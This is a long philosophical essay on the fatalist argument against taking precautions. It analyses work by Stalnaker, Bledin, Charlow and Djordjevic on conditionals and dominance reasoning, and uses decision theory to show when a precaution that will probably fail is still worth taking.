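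The omission is easy to miss because "killed" and "not killed" seem to cover everyone. A woman whom only the shelter can save will be "not killed" if she goes there and "killed" if she stays where she is. The fatalist infers that she was safe anyway if she survives, and that nothing could have saved her if she dies. Dummett objected to the first inference when he denied that your survival shows the shelter was unnecessary.

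Lewis's remedy still relies on conditionals, since "saved only by sheltering" means that you would live if you went to the shelter and would die if you stayed. Anyone who doubts that there are such facts can use Jeffrey's formula, which requires only the probability of being killed given each act. The two methods agree about the air raid, but they can disagree when an act is evidence for a state without helping to cause it, because causal decision theory counts only causal dependence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

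### Why the fatalist's sentences still sound true

This advice covers which tables to avoid and how to calculate, but it doesn't explain why the fatalist's sentences sound true. Charlow raises this difficulty with his argument for smoking. He concedes that its table, with the columns "cancer" and "no cancer", is ill-formed by any standard a decision theorist might choose. But people can still easily hear "If I get cancer, it's better to smoke" and "If I don't get cancer, it's better to smoke" as true. They can also accept "If I get cancer or I don't, it's better to smoke", which seems to sum up the other two. They cannot accept "It's better to smoke", although it appears to follow by modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer B from "if A, then B" and A. A smoker who redraws his table will make a better decision, but he still won't know which of the sentences is false or, if none is, which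 step is invalid.

One possible answer is that the conditionals sound natural but are false. Charlow reports a proposal of this kind by Cantwell, based on Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. On that theory, the value of smoking depends on what happens in the nearest possible situations in which you smoke. Smoking causes cancer, so some of those situations are very bad, and you don't generally do better by smoking. Cantwell concludes that at least one of the two conditionals is false. Charlow accepts that this view is consistent but sees it as a weakness that the theory cannot produce a reading that competent speakers hear easily.

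Charlow himself thinks that people judge the sentences true relative to a badly formed way of posing the question, and that we need a theory of rational choice, such as decision theory, to identify which ways are badly formed. This gives decision theorists a useful task, but it also suggests that the fatalist's premises should stop sounding true once the question is posed properly, and in Bledin's bomb example they still sound true.

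Suppose a woman uses the three-bomb table and does the sums correctly. If she assumes that she will be killed, staying is better, because it gives −100 whether the bomb is small or large, while sheltering gives −101, since the bomb must then be large. If she assumes that she will survive, staying is again better, because it gives +100, since there must then be no bomb, while sheltering gives +99, with either a small bomb or none. She therefore agrees with both of the fatalist's premises, but she still goes to the shelter, because sheltering has an expected utility of +32.3 and staying has one of −33.3. The fatalist's choice of columns can't explain why the premises sound true to her, because she isn't using those columns.

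## The view that the last step does not follow

The woman who works through the three bombs agrees with both of the fatalist's premises and goes to the shelter anyway. If she is right about the premises and right to go, the step from the premises to the conclusion must be faulty. The oldest version of this view is in *Indicative Conditionals*, where Stalnaker argues that each half of the fatalist's argument is good reasoning but that the fatalist is not entitled to combine them.

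### Reasonable and valid inferences

In Stalnaker's example, someone who knows that either the butler or the gardener committed a murder infers that if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did. If this inference were valid, "the butler did it" would also imply that conditional, because it implies that the butler or the gardener did it. But being sure that the butler is guilty gives a detective no reason to suspect the gardener. Stalnaker concludes that the original inference is invalid, and that it seems good because it is what he calls "reasonable".

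An inference is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. It is reasonable if anyone who accepts the premises, in a context where it is appropriate to assert or suppose them, is committed to the conclusion. An inference can be reasonable without being valid because the content of a conditional depends on what people take for granted when they use it. On Stalnaker's theory, "if A, then B" is true if B is true in the situation that is most like the actual one among those where A is true. For an indicative conditional, people normally look for that situation among the possibilities they still regard as open. So people who all accept that the murderer used an ice pick will also accept that if the butler did it, he used one.

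For the air raid, Stalnaker writes K for "I will be killed", P for "I take precautions", Q for "precautions are ineffective" and R for "precautions are unnecessary". The eight lines become:

1. K or not-K.
2. Suppose K.
3. If P, then K.
4. Q.
5. Suppose not-K.
6. If not-P, then not-K.
7. R.
8. Q or R.

Bledin's three bombs, though devised long after Stalnaker wrote, help to show what happens between lines 2 and 3. Say that a small bomb is on its way and that you are going to stay at the table and die. K is then true. In the most similar situation in which you take precautions, the same small bomb falls while you are in the shelter, and you live. So "if P, then K" is false although K is true, and the inference from K to "if P, then K" is invalid. But once you suppose K, you no longer treat situations in which you live as open. The only open situations in which you take precautions are then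 those with a large bomb, and you die in all of them. So under that supposition you have to accept "if P, then K", and Stalnaker thinks you should also accept Q. Supposing not-K leads to R in the same way, because the only open situations in which you stay at the table are then those with no bomb.

Line 8 comes from constructive dilemma, which is safe if both short arguments are valid. If they are only reasonable inferences, they guarantee only that anyone who accepts K must accept Q and anyone who accepts not-K must accept R. The woman at the supper table accepts "K or not-K", but she accepts neither K nor not-K, so she is committed to neither Q nor R. If the bomb is small, line 8 is false, because she needs the shelter and it would save her.

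Stalnaker grants that you could reasonably conclude that precautions were pointless if you had good reason to accept that you were going to be killed and had not yet decided what to do. But line 1 gives nobody such a reason. The fatalist uses information you don't have to reach Q and R, then keeps these conclusions after withdrawing that information.

### Ruling out the alternative

*Assumptions, Hypotheses, and Antecedents* (Djordjevic 2020) reaches much the same diagnosis by distinguishing two kinds of argument. Most arguments preserve truth, so if the premises are true, the conclusion is too. Logicians also use arguments that preserve validity, in which the conclusion is a logical truth if the premises are. Some inferences preserve validity but not truth, such as the inference from A to "necessarily A". If A is a logical truth, so is "necessarily A", but it can be raining without necessarily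 raining.

Constructive dilemma works for arguments that preserve truth but fails for arguments that preserve only validity. Djordjevic gives the example of arguing from "it is raining" to "it is necessarily raining", and from "it is not raining" to "it is necessarily not raining", then concluding that one or the other is necessary because it must be either raining or not. The first two arguments preserve validity but not truth. They don't support the conclusion, because "it is raining or it is not" is a logical truth although neither half of it is.

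People often suppose something so firmly that they stop considering the alternative, even if they don't take it to be a logical truth. Djordjevic thinks that such a supposition behaves like a necessary truth for as long as it lasts. If you have ruled out your survival, it follows that you will die even if you take precautions. That doesn't follow if you suppose only that you will in fact die, because the shelter might have saved you. On his account, the fatalist's two short arguments seem good because people rule out the alternative when they make the supposition. The whole argument seems good because they treat it as an ordinary truth-preserving argument, but the fatalist can't rely on both readings at once.

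Djordjevic claims that his distinction covers more cases than Stalnaker's, which is limited to indicative conditionals whose first part is still an open possibility. Years after the raid, someone who knows that a man took no precautions might argue that if he was killed, he would have been killed even if he had taken them. Stalnaker's notion of a reasonable inference does not apply to this conditional, since everyone knows that the man took none. But the past-tense argument may not need much explaining, because few people would find it persuasive. A widow who hears that her husband would have died even in the shelter will want evidence, such as what kind of bomb it was. Djordjevic would reply that she has stopped ruling out that he would have survived there. If so, this might explain why the fatalist is more convincing before a raid than after it.

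### Two readings of "whether or not"

In Stalnaker's version, the fatalist has to derive his claims about precautions from suppositions. Bledin lets him start with two conditionals about what you are better off doing. The fatalist then needs one rule to join the conditionals into an unconditional and another to drop its first half and reach his conclusion.

Bledin accepts the two premises on one natural reading, in which you add to your information that you are going to be killed and then ask which act is better. He admits that the premises sound much less plausible on other readings, such as one in which you suppose that you will be killed but still judge the acts by what you actually know. He gives the fatalist the favourable reading because arguments of the same form can fail even when their premises are innocuous.

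His example is a missing cat. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and one grey, and Grandma Pearl has two grey and one orange. One of the six is missing, and each is equally likely to be the one. Three of the six are orange and three are grey, so the missing cat is equally likely to be either colour. But if Rose lost a cat, the chance that it was orange is two in three, and if Pearl lost a cat, the chance is one in three. So the two colours are not equally likely in either case, even though they are equally likely overall. The example involves no choice, and the cat's colour does not depend on anyone's act.

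According to Bledin, which of the fatalist's two rules fails depends on how we read "whether". On what he calls the flattened reading, we add to our information that at least one of the alternatives is true, and then judge the main clause. We already know that Rose or Pearl lost a cat, so this adds nothing, and the whole sentence means the same as its main clause, "an orange cat and a grey cat are not equally likely to be missing". On this reading, we can safely drop the "whether" clause, but we can't safely join the two conditionals into a "whether" sentence.

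On the pointwise reading, an unconditional holds if its main clause passes a separate check for each alternative. You add the first alternative to your information and check the main clause, then go back to your original information and do the same with the second. On this reading you can safely join the conditionals, and the sentence about the cats is true, but you can't drop its first half.

Bledin has evidence that people use the pointwise reading. Suppose all we know is that Julia is on holiday in either Venezuela or Brazil. We can sensibly say she might be in Caracas. But it sounds absurd to say "Whether Julia is vacationing in Venezuela or Brazil, she might be in Caracas". On the flattened reading, the two sentences should be equally acceptable. The pointwise reading explains the absurdity, because she can't be in Caracas if she is in Brazil.

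So neither reading supports the fatalist's conclusion that you are better off staying. On the flattened reading, he doesn't establish that you are better off staying whether or not you are going to be killed. On the pointwise reading, he does, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

### The air raid under each supposition

Bledin checks this diagnosis against the three bombs. Supposing that you will be killed raises the probability of a large bomb from 1/3 to 1 if you shelter, but only to 1/2 if you stay, because a small bomb could then be what kills you. Supposing that you will survive rules out every bomb if you stay, but leaves a small bomb and no bomb equally likely if you shelter. The expected utilities are:

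| | Supposing you will be killed | Supposing you will survive | Supposing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | −101 | +99 | +32.3 |
| Stay | −100 | +100 | −33.3 |

Staying is better by 1 in each of the first two columns and worse by almost 66 in the third. This is because each supposition changes your beliefs about the bombs differently for each act. If you suppose that you shelter and are killed, the raid is one in which the shelter is useless, but if you suppose that you stay and are killed, the bomb may be a small one that the shelter would have stopped. The comparison of −101 with −100 leaves out the chance that the shelter saves you, because you have already supposed that you are killed.

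For Bledin, then, whether "you are better off staying" is correct depends on the body of information it is relative to. It is correct relative to your information plus the news that you will be killed, and also if the news is instead that you will survive. It is incorrect relative to the information you have, which includes neither piece of news.

Many other sentences do not cause this trouble. If pasta is 90 per cent likely when Rodrigo cooks and 70 per cent likely when Brenda does, its overall probability must lie between 70 and 90 per cent, so we can conclude that dinner is probably pasta. Bledin calls a sentence coarsely distributive if it must hold outright whenever it holds under each of a set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true. "Dinner is probably pasta" has this property. "An orange cat and a grey cat are not equally likely to be missing" lacks it, because probabilities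 of two-thirds and one-third can average to a half. "You are better off staying" also lacks it, as the air raid example shows.

### A question as a premise

Bledin's case may look like a counterexample to modus ponens. The fatalist has established that you are better off staying whether or not you will be killed, and it is trivially true that you will be killed or you won't, so modus ponens seems to give him his conclusion. Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, an earlier draft of his work on the smoking argument, offers that argument as a new counterexample to the rule. Its one-sentence abstract reads, "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking."

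Bledin replies that the fatalist hasn't used modus ponens. The first half of the fatalist's unconditional is the question whether or not you are going to be killed. To apply the rule, he would need that question as his other premise, and the statement "you will be killed or you won't" is not the same as the question. Bledin holds that a person's information supports a question used as a premise only if it settles the question. Charlow quotes an example of an inference from one question to another from Bledin's longer paper, in which any information that settles how much a Bitcoin is worth in dollars also settles whether it is worth more than a thousand dollars.

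On this account, modus ponens holds for unconditionals. If your information settles whether you will be killed and supports the claim that you are better off staying either way, it supports staying. But at the supper table, your information doesn't settle whether you will be killed. If the fatalist adds that question as a premise, they show only that staying is better for someone who knows whether they will be killed.

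To make this work, Bledin changes the usual definition of a valid argument so that it must preserve support instead of truth. If a person's information, preferences and way of deciding support the premises of a valid argument, they also support its conclusion. In the version published in *Noûs* in 2020, Bledin describes his larger aim as challenging accounts that define good deductive argument by the preservation of truth.

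Charlow is puzzled that the fatalist may not simply add the question as a premise. Everyone in the discussion has already thought of it, and raising a question requires no evidence. On Bledin's account, however, using a question as a premise means having an answer to it. Bledin can define his terms this way, but then modus ponens for unconditionals is seldom needed. Anyone who knows she will survive can apply the ordinary rule to "if you are not going to be killed, you are better off staying". The unconditional version is mainly useful for reasoning about someone else, when you know that she has the answer but not what it is.

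### Charlow's argument for smoking

Charlow thinks his argument for smoking is harder to dismiss than the version of the fatalist argument that Dummett and Stalnaker discuss. It isn't obvious that precautions are pointless if you are going to be killed, because a reasonable precaution lowers your risk and so has a point even if it fails. The fatalist must therefore argue that they are pointless in that case, and Stalnaker has shown what is wrong with his argument. But someone with Charlow's preferences needs no argument for "if I get cancer, it's better to smoke". He only has to suppose that he will get cancer and notice that he would rather have had the cigarettes. Bledin's fatalist has the same advantage, since his argument is also about what is better.

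Charlow objects that Bledin rejects good arguments along with bad ones. Someone who chooses a phone contract because it is cheaper in both busy and quiet months seems to have reasoned well, yet her argument has the same form as the fatalist's. Charlow also argues that if smoking had no effect on the risk of cancer, "if I get cancer or I don't, it's better to smoke" would be an excellent reason to smoke. He concludes that the inference is good as long as the states do not depend on the acts.

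He therefore keeps modus ponens and restricts the cases to which his logic applies. He models a person's view of a decision as a set of states, a set of acts, probabilities and values, and he calls the model reasonable only if

P(s | a) = P(s)

for every state *s* and act *a*. This is the condition of act-independence, and a table with the columns "cancer" and "no cancer" violates it. On Charlow's theory, nobody is entitled to infer anything from such a table about whether to smoke.

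Charlow compares this with a familiar argument about probabilities. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He should be willing to pay 55 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 55 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so he loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. The usual response is to tell him to correct his probabilities, since they can't add up to more than 1. Nobody proposes giving up a rule of logic because of him. Charlow wants us to tell the smoker, likewise, to correct his description of the choice.

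This works for the smoker, but the woman with the three-bomb table has nothing to correct, yet still finds the fatalist's premises true. Charlow's formal theory suggests a reply, because in it "if A, then B" has a value only if each column of the table falls entirely inside A or entirely outside it. "You are going to be killed" splits the small-bomb column, since a small bomb kills you if you stay but not if you shelter. So Charlow could say that the conditional has no value on the three-bomb table, and that a woman who hears it as true has switched to the fatalist's table without noticing.

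Some people may well do that, but she doesn't have to. She can suppose that she will be killed, revise her probabilities for the three bombs, and get −101 and −100 without changing her columns. Bledin's explanation fits what she does better than Charlow's.

### The trapped miners

A well-known case about trapped miners shows that a similar inference can fail even when the states are independent of the acts. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, took it from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody above ground knows which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If the rescuers block the right one, everybody lives, and if they block the wrong one, everybody drowns. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and drowns only the miner who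 is lowest down. The number of miners saved is:

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. The arithmetic supports this, because if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. To save the most miners on average, the rescuers should block shaft A only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that the miners are in it.

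The rescuers ought to block neither A nor B. But while they are deciding, they will also naturally accept that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since they know that the miners are in one or the other, these claims seem to imply the false conclusion that either they ought to block A or they ought to block B.

The mistake here is much like the fatalist's. When the rescuers suppose that the miners are in A, they reason as if they knew it, but blocking A would be right only if they did know it. The mistake does not come from the columns, since the miners' location does not depend on what the rescuers do. The case is not a counterexample to dominance either, because no single act is best in both columns. Blocking neither shaft is also a sensible precaution that the rescuers know is not the best one available, since they are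 certain that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

One might try to avoid the problem by denying that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. On this view, you ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those nobody knows, so the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this sense of "ought" is useless to someone who has to decide. It also implies that a driver ought to speed through a blind crossing whenever no car happens to be coming.

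Another response is to reject the two conditionals and accept only "if we know that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". This fits the rescuers' deliberation, but not the advice they might receive. Someone who knows that the miners are in A can correct a rescuer who says "We ought to block neither shaft" by telling her "No, you ought to block shaft A". If "ought" depended only on what the rescuer knew, she would be right and her adviser wrong.

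Charlow, like many moral philosophers, distinguishes two senses of "best". Blocking a shaft is best in the sense that a suitably informed adviser would recommend it, but not in the sense that matters when you have to decide. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard about someone lost in the woods without a map or compass. An informed adviser would tell her to walk towards her car, but since she doesn't know where it is, she does better to keep to a straight line or go consistently downhill. Charlow argues that the conclusion of the miners argument is true in the adviser's sense, while the conclusion of the argument for smoking is true in neither sense, since an informed adviser might well tell you that smoking would give you cancer.

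Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that two senses of "ought" are enough. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuers about the water. He knows that if they leave both shafts open, a wall will collapse and seal off A. Everyone will then be saved if the miners are in A, and everyone will drown if they are in B. If the rescuers block A, only one miner will drown wherever the miners are, so he tells them to block A. On the rescuers' own information, they should block neither shaft. In light of all the facts, they should leave both open if the miners are in A and block B if they are in B, so blocking A is never best. The adviser must therefore be using a third sense of "ought", and further cases would require still more senses. Charlow may be able to answer by appealing to his "relevantly informed" adviser, but he would have to say how much such an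 adviser knows.

### Which rule to give up

Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens for indicative conditionals, but they keep the usual rules for "or" and argue that most everyday uses of modus ponens are still acceptable. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, returns to Kolodny and MacFarlane's claim that any adequate theory of words such as "ought" should treat modus ponens as invalid, so philosophers have not settled the matter.

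Djordjevic thinks that modus ponens is part of what "if" means and that nobody should give it up. He applies his distinction to an older counterexample by the philosopher Vann McGee. Polls before the 1980 American election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also accepted that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Djordjevic answers that the long conditional sounds true only because people stop considering Carter when they suppose that a Republican won. He thinks it is false as an ordinary conditional, so the example does not threaten modus ponens. He doesn't claim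 to have refuted the philosophers who reject the rule, and he expects people to choose between the theories by their overall success.

Stalnaker, Bledin and, in his later draft, Charlow also keep modus ponens but restrict other parts of the reasoning. Stalnaker lets us use constructive dilemma to combine valid arguments but not merely reasonable ones. Bledin denies that we can always drop "whether or not". Charlow excludes badly described decisions from his logic.

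Bledin and Charlow also disagree about whether logic or decision theory should explain the fatalist's error. Charlow favors decision theory. The missing cat case makes this view hard to defend as a general account, because the same pattern of inference fails there without anyone making a decision. Bledin can explain both failures by the way a supposition changes a person's information. But to know whether she can trust her reasoning about phone contracts, a person has to ask whether the number of calls she makes depends on the contract she chooses. If a cheap rate would lead her to make many more calls, the contract that is better for both heavy and light users could still leave her worse off.

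## The view that a precaution likely to fail can still be worth taking

None of the replies to the fatalist helps someone who has real evidence that her precaution will fail, such as the woman whose brick surface shelter is a type that usually collapses after a near hit. A shelter that usually fails may still lower her risk of being killed, so she can't conclude from this evidence alone that there is no point in going. Whether she should go depends on how much the shelter lowers that risk.

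### How much a precaution has to achieve

Let p be the probability of the harm if you do without the precaution, and q the probability if you take it. Let H be the size of the harm and C the cost of the precaution, both in units of utility. Taking as zero the result in which you pay nothing and come to no harm:

EU(take) = −qH − C

EU(skip) = −pH

The first is greater than the second when

(p − q) × H > C

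So the precaution is worth taking if the drop in the probability of the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost. With Bledin's values of 200 for H and 1 for C, the break-even drop is 0.5 percentage points, as it was with the three bombs.

This drop depends on p, the risk of death at home, as well as on how often the shelter fails. Let s be the share of deaths at home that the shelter would prevent, and suppose it never kills anyone who would have lived. The drop is then p × s. In Bledin's raid, where people who stay at home have a two-in-three chance of dying, a shelter that fails 99 times in 100 still lowers the risk by about 0.67 percentage points and is worth entering. In the milder raid imagined earlier, only 2 per cent of those who stay at home die. A shelter that fails 70 per cent of the time then lowers the risk by 0.6 points, which is enough to make it worth entering,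 while one that fails 80 per cent of the time lowers it by 0.4, which is not.

These thresholds depend on Bledin's numbers, and few people would consider death only 200 times as bad as an interrupted supper. If death is 100,000 times as bad, reducing the risk of death by a thousandth of a percentage point is enough to justify the trip. That reduction must account for any deaths the shelter itself causes.

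### States in which nothing changes

You can apply the rule without deciding how the raid, or any other danger, is likely to turn out. Suppose a householder hears that the river is rising. She thinks it 90 per cent likely that the water will get in whether or not she puts sandbags at the door, 9 per cent likely that it will never reach the door, and 1 per cent likely that the sandbags will keep it out. A flooded ground floor would cost her £50,000, and the sandbags cost £300. Counting pounds as utility, her expected gain from buying them is

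0.01 × £50,000 − £300 = £200

The answer is still £200 if she instead thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that the water will get in regardless and a 90 per cent chance that it will stay away. In both of those cases the sandbags only cost her money, so to compare buying them with doing nothing, the only probability she needs is that of the remaining case, where they make a difference. She can therefore think the water will very likely get in whatever she does and still have a good reason to buy them.

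This is different from assuming that the sandbags will work. If she assumes that, she will think she is gaining £49,700. By the same reasoning, she will pay £5,000 for a steel barrier that also has only a 1 per cent chance of saving the floor, though that chance is worth £500. She may also overlook things she could do if the water gets in. If carrying the furniture upstairs would then save £4,000, it is worth £3,600 to her in the 90 per cent state alone. She can ignore a state only if none of the acts she is comparing makes a difference in it, so she can't ignore the high water once moving the furniture is one of those acts.

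Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI will very probably destroy humanity, warned in 2022 against planning only for convenient, unlikely worlds. People in a desperate position may argue that they might as well assume their plan can work, because everyone is doomed if it can't. Yudkowsky worries that they won't stop at one such assumption. If they make three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of one in a thousand.

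Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the warning but finds Yudkowsky's slogan, "dying with dignity", demotivating. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for the draws that could still win the game, called "outs", and plays to be ready if one comes. Ladish thinks any workable plan for surviving advanced AI will need several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time.

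Improving one part of a plan when the other parts will probably fail is sound as long as you remember how unlikely the others are to succeed. Suppose a plan needs three parts to succeed, and two of them each have a 20 per cent chance, independently of each other and of the third. Raising the third part's chance from 10 per cent to 60 per cent raises the whole plan's chance from 0.4 per cent to 2.4 per cent. That may well be worth doing, but the 50-point improvement in one part adds only 2 percentage points to the plan's chance of success.

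Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while in life you never know all your outs. By playing for the ones you can think of, you may ruin others you haven't noticed. The householder might pile her sandbags over the drain that would have emptied the street. So she needs a positive reason to believe that the sandbags change nothing in the states she ignores, and not having thought of any effect is a poor one.

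### Several precautions that each usually fail

In Ladish's kind of plan every part has to succeed. It is often enough, though, for one precaution out of several to succeed, and then a set of poor precautions can be a good one. Suppose a sailor who might have to abandon ship packs five things for attracting attention: flares, a radio, a mirror, a whistle and a bright flag. Each would fail to bring rescue 70 per cent of the time. The chance that they all fail depends on whether they tend to fail on the same occasions:

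| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 70% |
| 4 | 24% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 70% |

If the failures are independent, the sailor will probably be rescued, even though each of the five is likely to fail. If the failures are perfectly correlated, having all five gives the sailor no better chance of rescue than having only the first.

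The truth is likely to be somewhere in between, because all five will fail if no ship comes within range. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of that, and that otherwise each item fails half the time, independently of the rest. Each still fails 70 per cent of the time overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), but all five fail together in about 42 per cent of cases (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵). Adding more mirrors and whistles cannot bring this below 40 per cent. A satellite beacon that fails as often as each of these might be worth more than everything else in the locker, because it could reach people far away.

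Even when the failures are independent, each extra item helps less than the one before. The first lowers the chance of not being rescued by 30 percentage points and the fifth by about 7. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that he has to abandon ship, that he will die if nobody comes, and that death is 200 times as bad for him as packing one item. An item is then worth packing if it lowers his risk of dying by more than 0.5 percentage points. The fifth lowers it by 0.72, the sixth by 0.504 and the seventh by 0.35, so he should pack six.

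### Money, effort and false confidence

The break-even rule compares taking a precaution with doing nothing, but there are often other options. If the sailor has £200 to spend, repairing the hull might do more good than buying a sixth signalling device, even if the device passes the test. People who complain that a futile precaution wastes resources are right whenever the same money or effort could be better used, even if the precaution is better than doing nothing. But sometimes there is no better use. The woman at the supper table can do little else in the next hour that would keep her alive.

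A precaution can also make people careless. Suppose a life jacket would save 30 per cent of the people who would otherwise drown after falling overboard. A sailor without one stays in harbour in bad weather and has a 2 per cent chance of falling overboard and drowning in a season. With the jacket on, he feels safe and goes out more, which raises his chance of a fall that would drown him without it to 3 per cent. His chance of drowning is now 70 per cent of 3 per cent, or 2.1 per cent, which is slightly higher than before.

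This objection is strongest against weak precautions, which are the ones this view defends. If a jacket prevents a share s of the deaths, the wearer's exposure to danger can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) before the benefit disappears. That is an increase of 43 per cent for a jacket that prevents 30 per cent of deaths, but only about 5 per cent for one that prevents 5 per cent. But the objection assumes that the sailor overrates his jacket. If he knows that it usually fails, he has no reason to go out in a gale because of it. Someone who expects a precaution to fail is less likely to be overconfident than someone whom the manufacturer has persuaded that it works.

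### Very small probabilities

More troublingly, the rule recommends a precaution that lowers the probability of harm only slightly, whatever its cost, if the harm is big enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that this consequence is hard to accept and also hard to avoid.

In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

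Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, you should give up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large. Under a timid theory, you may sometimes refuse an enormous increase in a possible gain to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. So giving up expected utility isn't enough to avoid all three features.

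Under expected utility theory, the choice between recklessness and timidity depends on whether there is a limit to how good or bad things can be. If no harm can be more than a million times as bad as taking a precaution, then a precaution that lowers the probability of harm by less than one in a million is never worth taking. Such a limit is somewhat plausible for good things, since the ten-thousandth happy year may add less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas find it much less plausible for bad things, because further years of suffering don't seem to become any less bad. This weakens the case for using such a limit to dismiss precautions against remote disasters, since those precautions are meant to prevent bad things.

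A simpler proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero, but this can expose someone to a large total risk. If he ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000, he can take 20,000 independent risks of 1 in 20,000, one at a time, and have about a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one of the harms.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to keep the ordinary advice without the extreme advice. He assumes that it is neither irrational nor required to give up a good chance of doing a lot of good for a minute chance of doing an astronomical amount. His proposal rests on stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer a given probability of a better result to the same probability of a worse one. This principle seems too weak to require anyone to shelter. In the three-bomb table, only staying at home can give the best result, +100, so sheltering does not dominate staying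 at home.

Tarsney argues that many people also care about how much good there is in the world as a whole, and are very unsure how much that is. Adding this background uncertainty to the value of each option makes small differences between the options at the top and bottom of the scale matter much less. He proves that with enough uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates in many ordinary choices, but that dominance is harder to reach when the option's advantage comes from a tiny probability of an extreme result. His theory can therefore require an agent to take ordinary long shots while leaving the most extreme ones optional. This depends on the agent caring about more than her own survival. It also makes what she ought to do about her own shelter depend on her uncertainty about the rest of the universe, which Tarsney admits looks implausible at first.

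Most precautions that will probably fail are nowhere near these probabilities. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, which defends work on AI safety against the journalist Dylan Matthews, quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. Matthews instead doubted that anyone could tell whether a donation to AI safety had a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰ of saving humanity. The response replies that his doubts about AI are no reason to put the chance anywhere near that low. This seems right, but the rule is useless to someone whose case for a precaution does depend on the difference between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰, because no record could distinguish those two chances the way a count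 of collapsed shelters can distinguish a 5 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent one.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A precaution can also be worth taking when it relies on many people and one person's contribution will probably make no difference. Suppose a village's flood wall needs 500 sandbags, and a resident thinks the others are equally likely to fill any number from 400 to 599. There is a 1 in 200 chance that they fill exactly 499, in which case her bag completes the wall. If a flood would do £1 million of damage, her bag has an expected value of £5,000 to the village. She might argue that her bag is unnecessary if the others fill 500 or more and ineffective if they fill too few, but like the fatalist's argument, this leaves out the case in which her action makes the difference.

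Kagan (2011, *Do I Make a Difference?*) uses this sort of calculation to defend consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Suppose you buy a chicken raised in a factory farm. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so your purchase is very unlikely to have any effect. But it has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if he ordered a new chicken after each sale.

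Kagan then notices a complication. Suppose the butcher sells 67 chickens in a day. The fiftieth customer triggered the second crate, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have triggered it instead. The result would therefore have been the same without any one of the 67. If he sells exactly 50, every customer made a difference, because without any one of them he would have ordered only one crate. A customer therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Someone who knows nothing about the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken's suffering.

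"Someone else will do it anyway" may well be true, but a person who only suspects it cannot treat it as certain. Kagan accepts it as a good excuse for someone who knows it is true. If reliable informants tell you that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, your purchase changes nothing, and he thinks consequentialists have no objection to your buying one, apart from any effect on other people's behaviour.

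Kagan argues that contributions can't all be too small to matter if together they make a difference. He discusses a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current so slightly that the victim supposedly can't feel the change. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when they are all on. If no single switch affected what he felt, his answer could never change. At least one switch must therefore make a perceptible difference, and anyone who flips a switch without knowing whether it is that one is again taking a chance.

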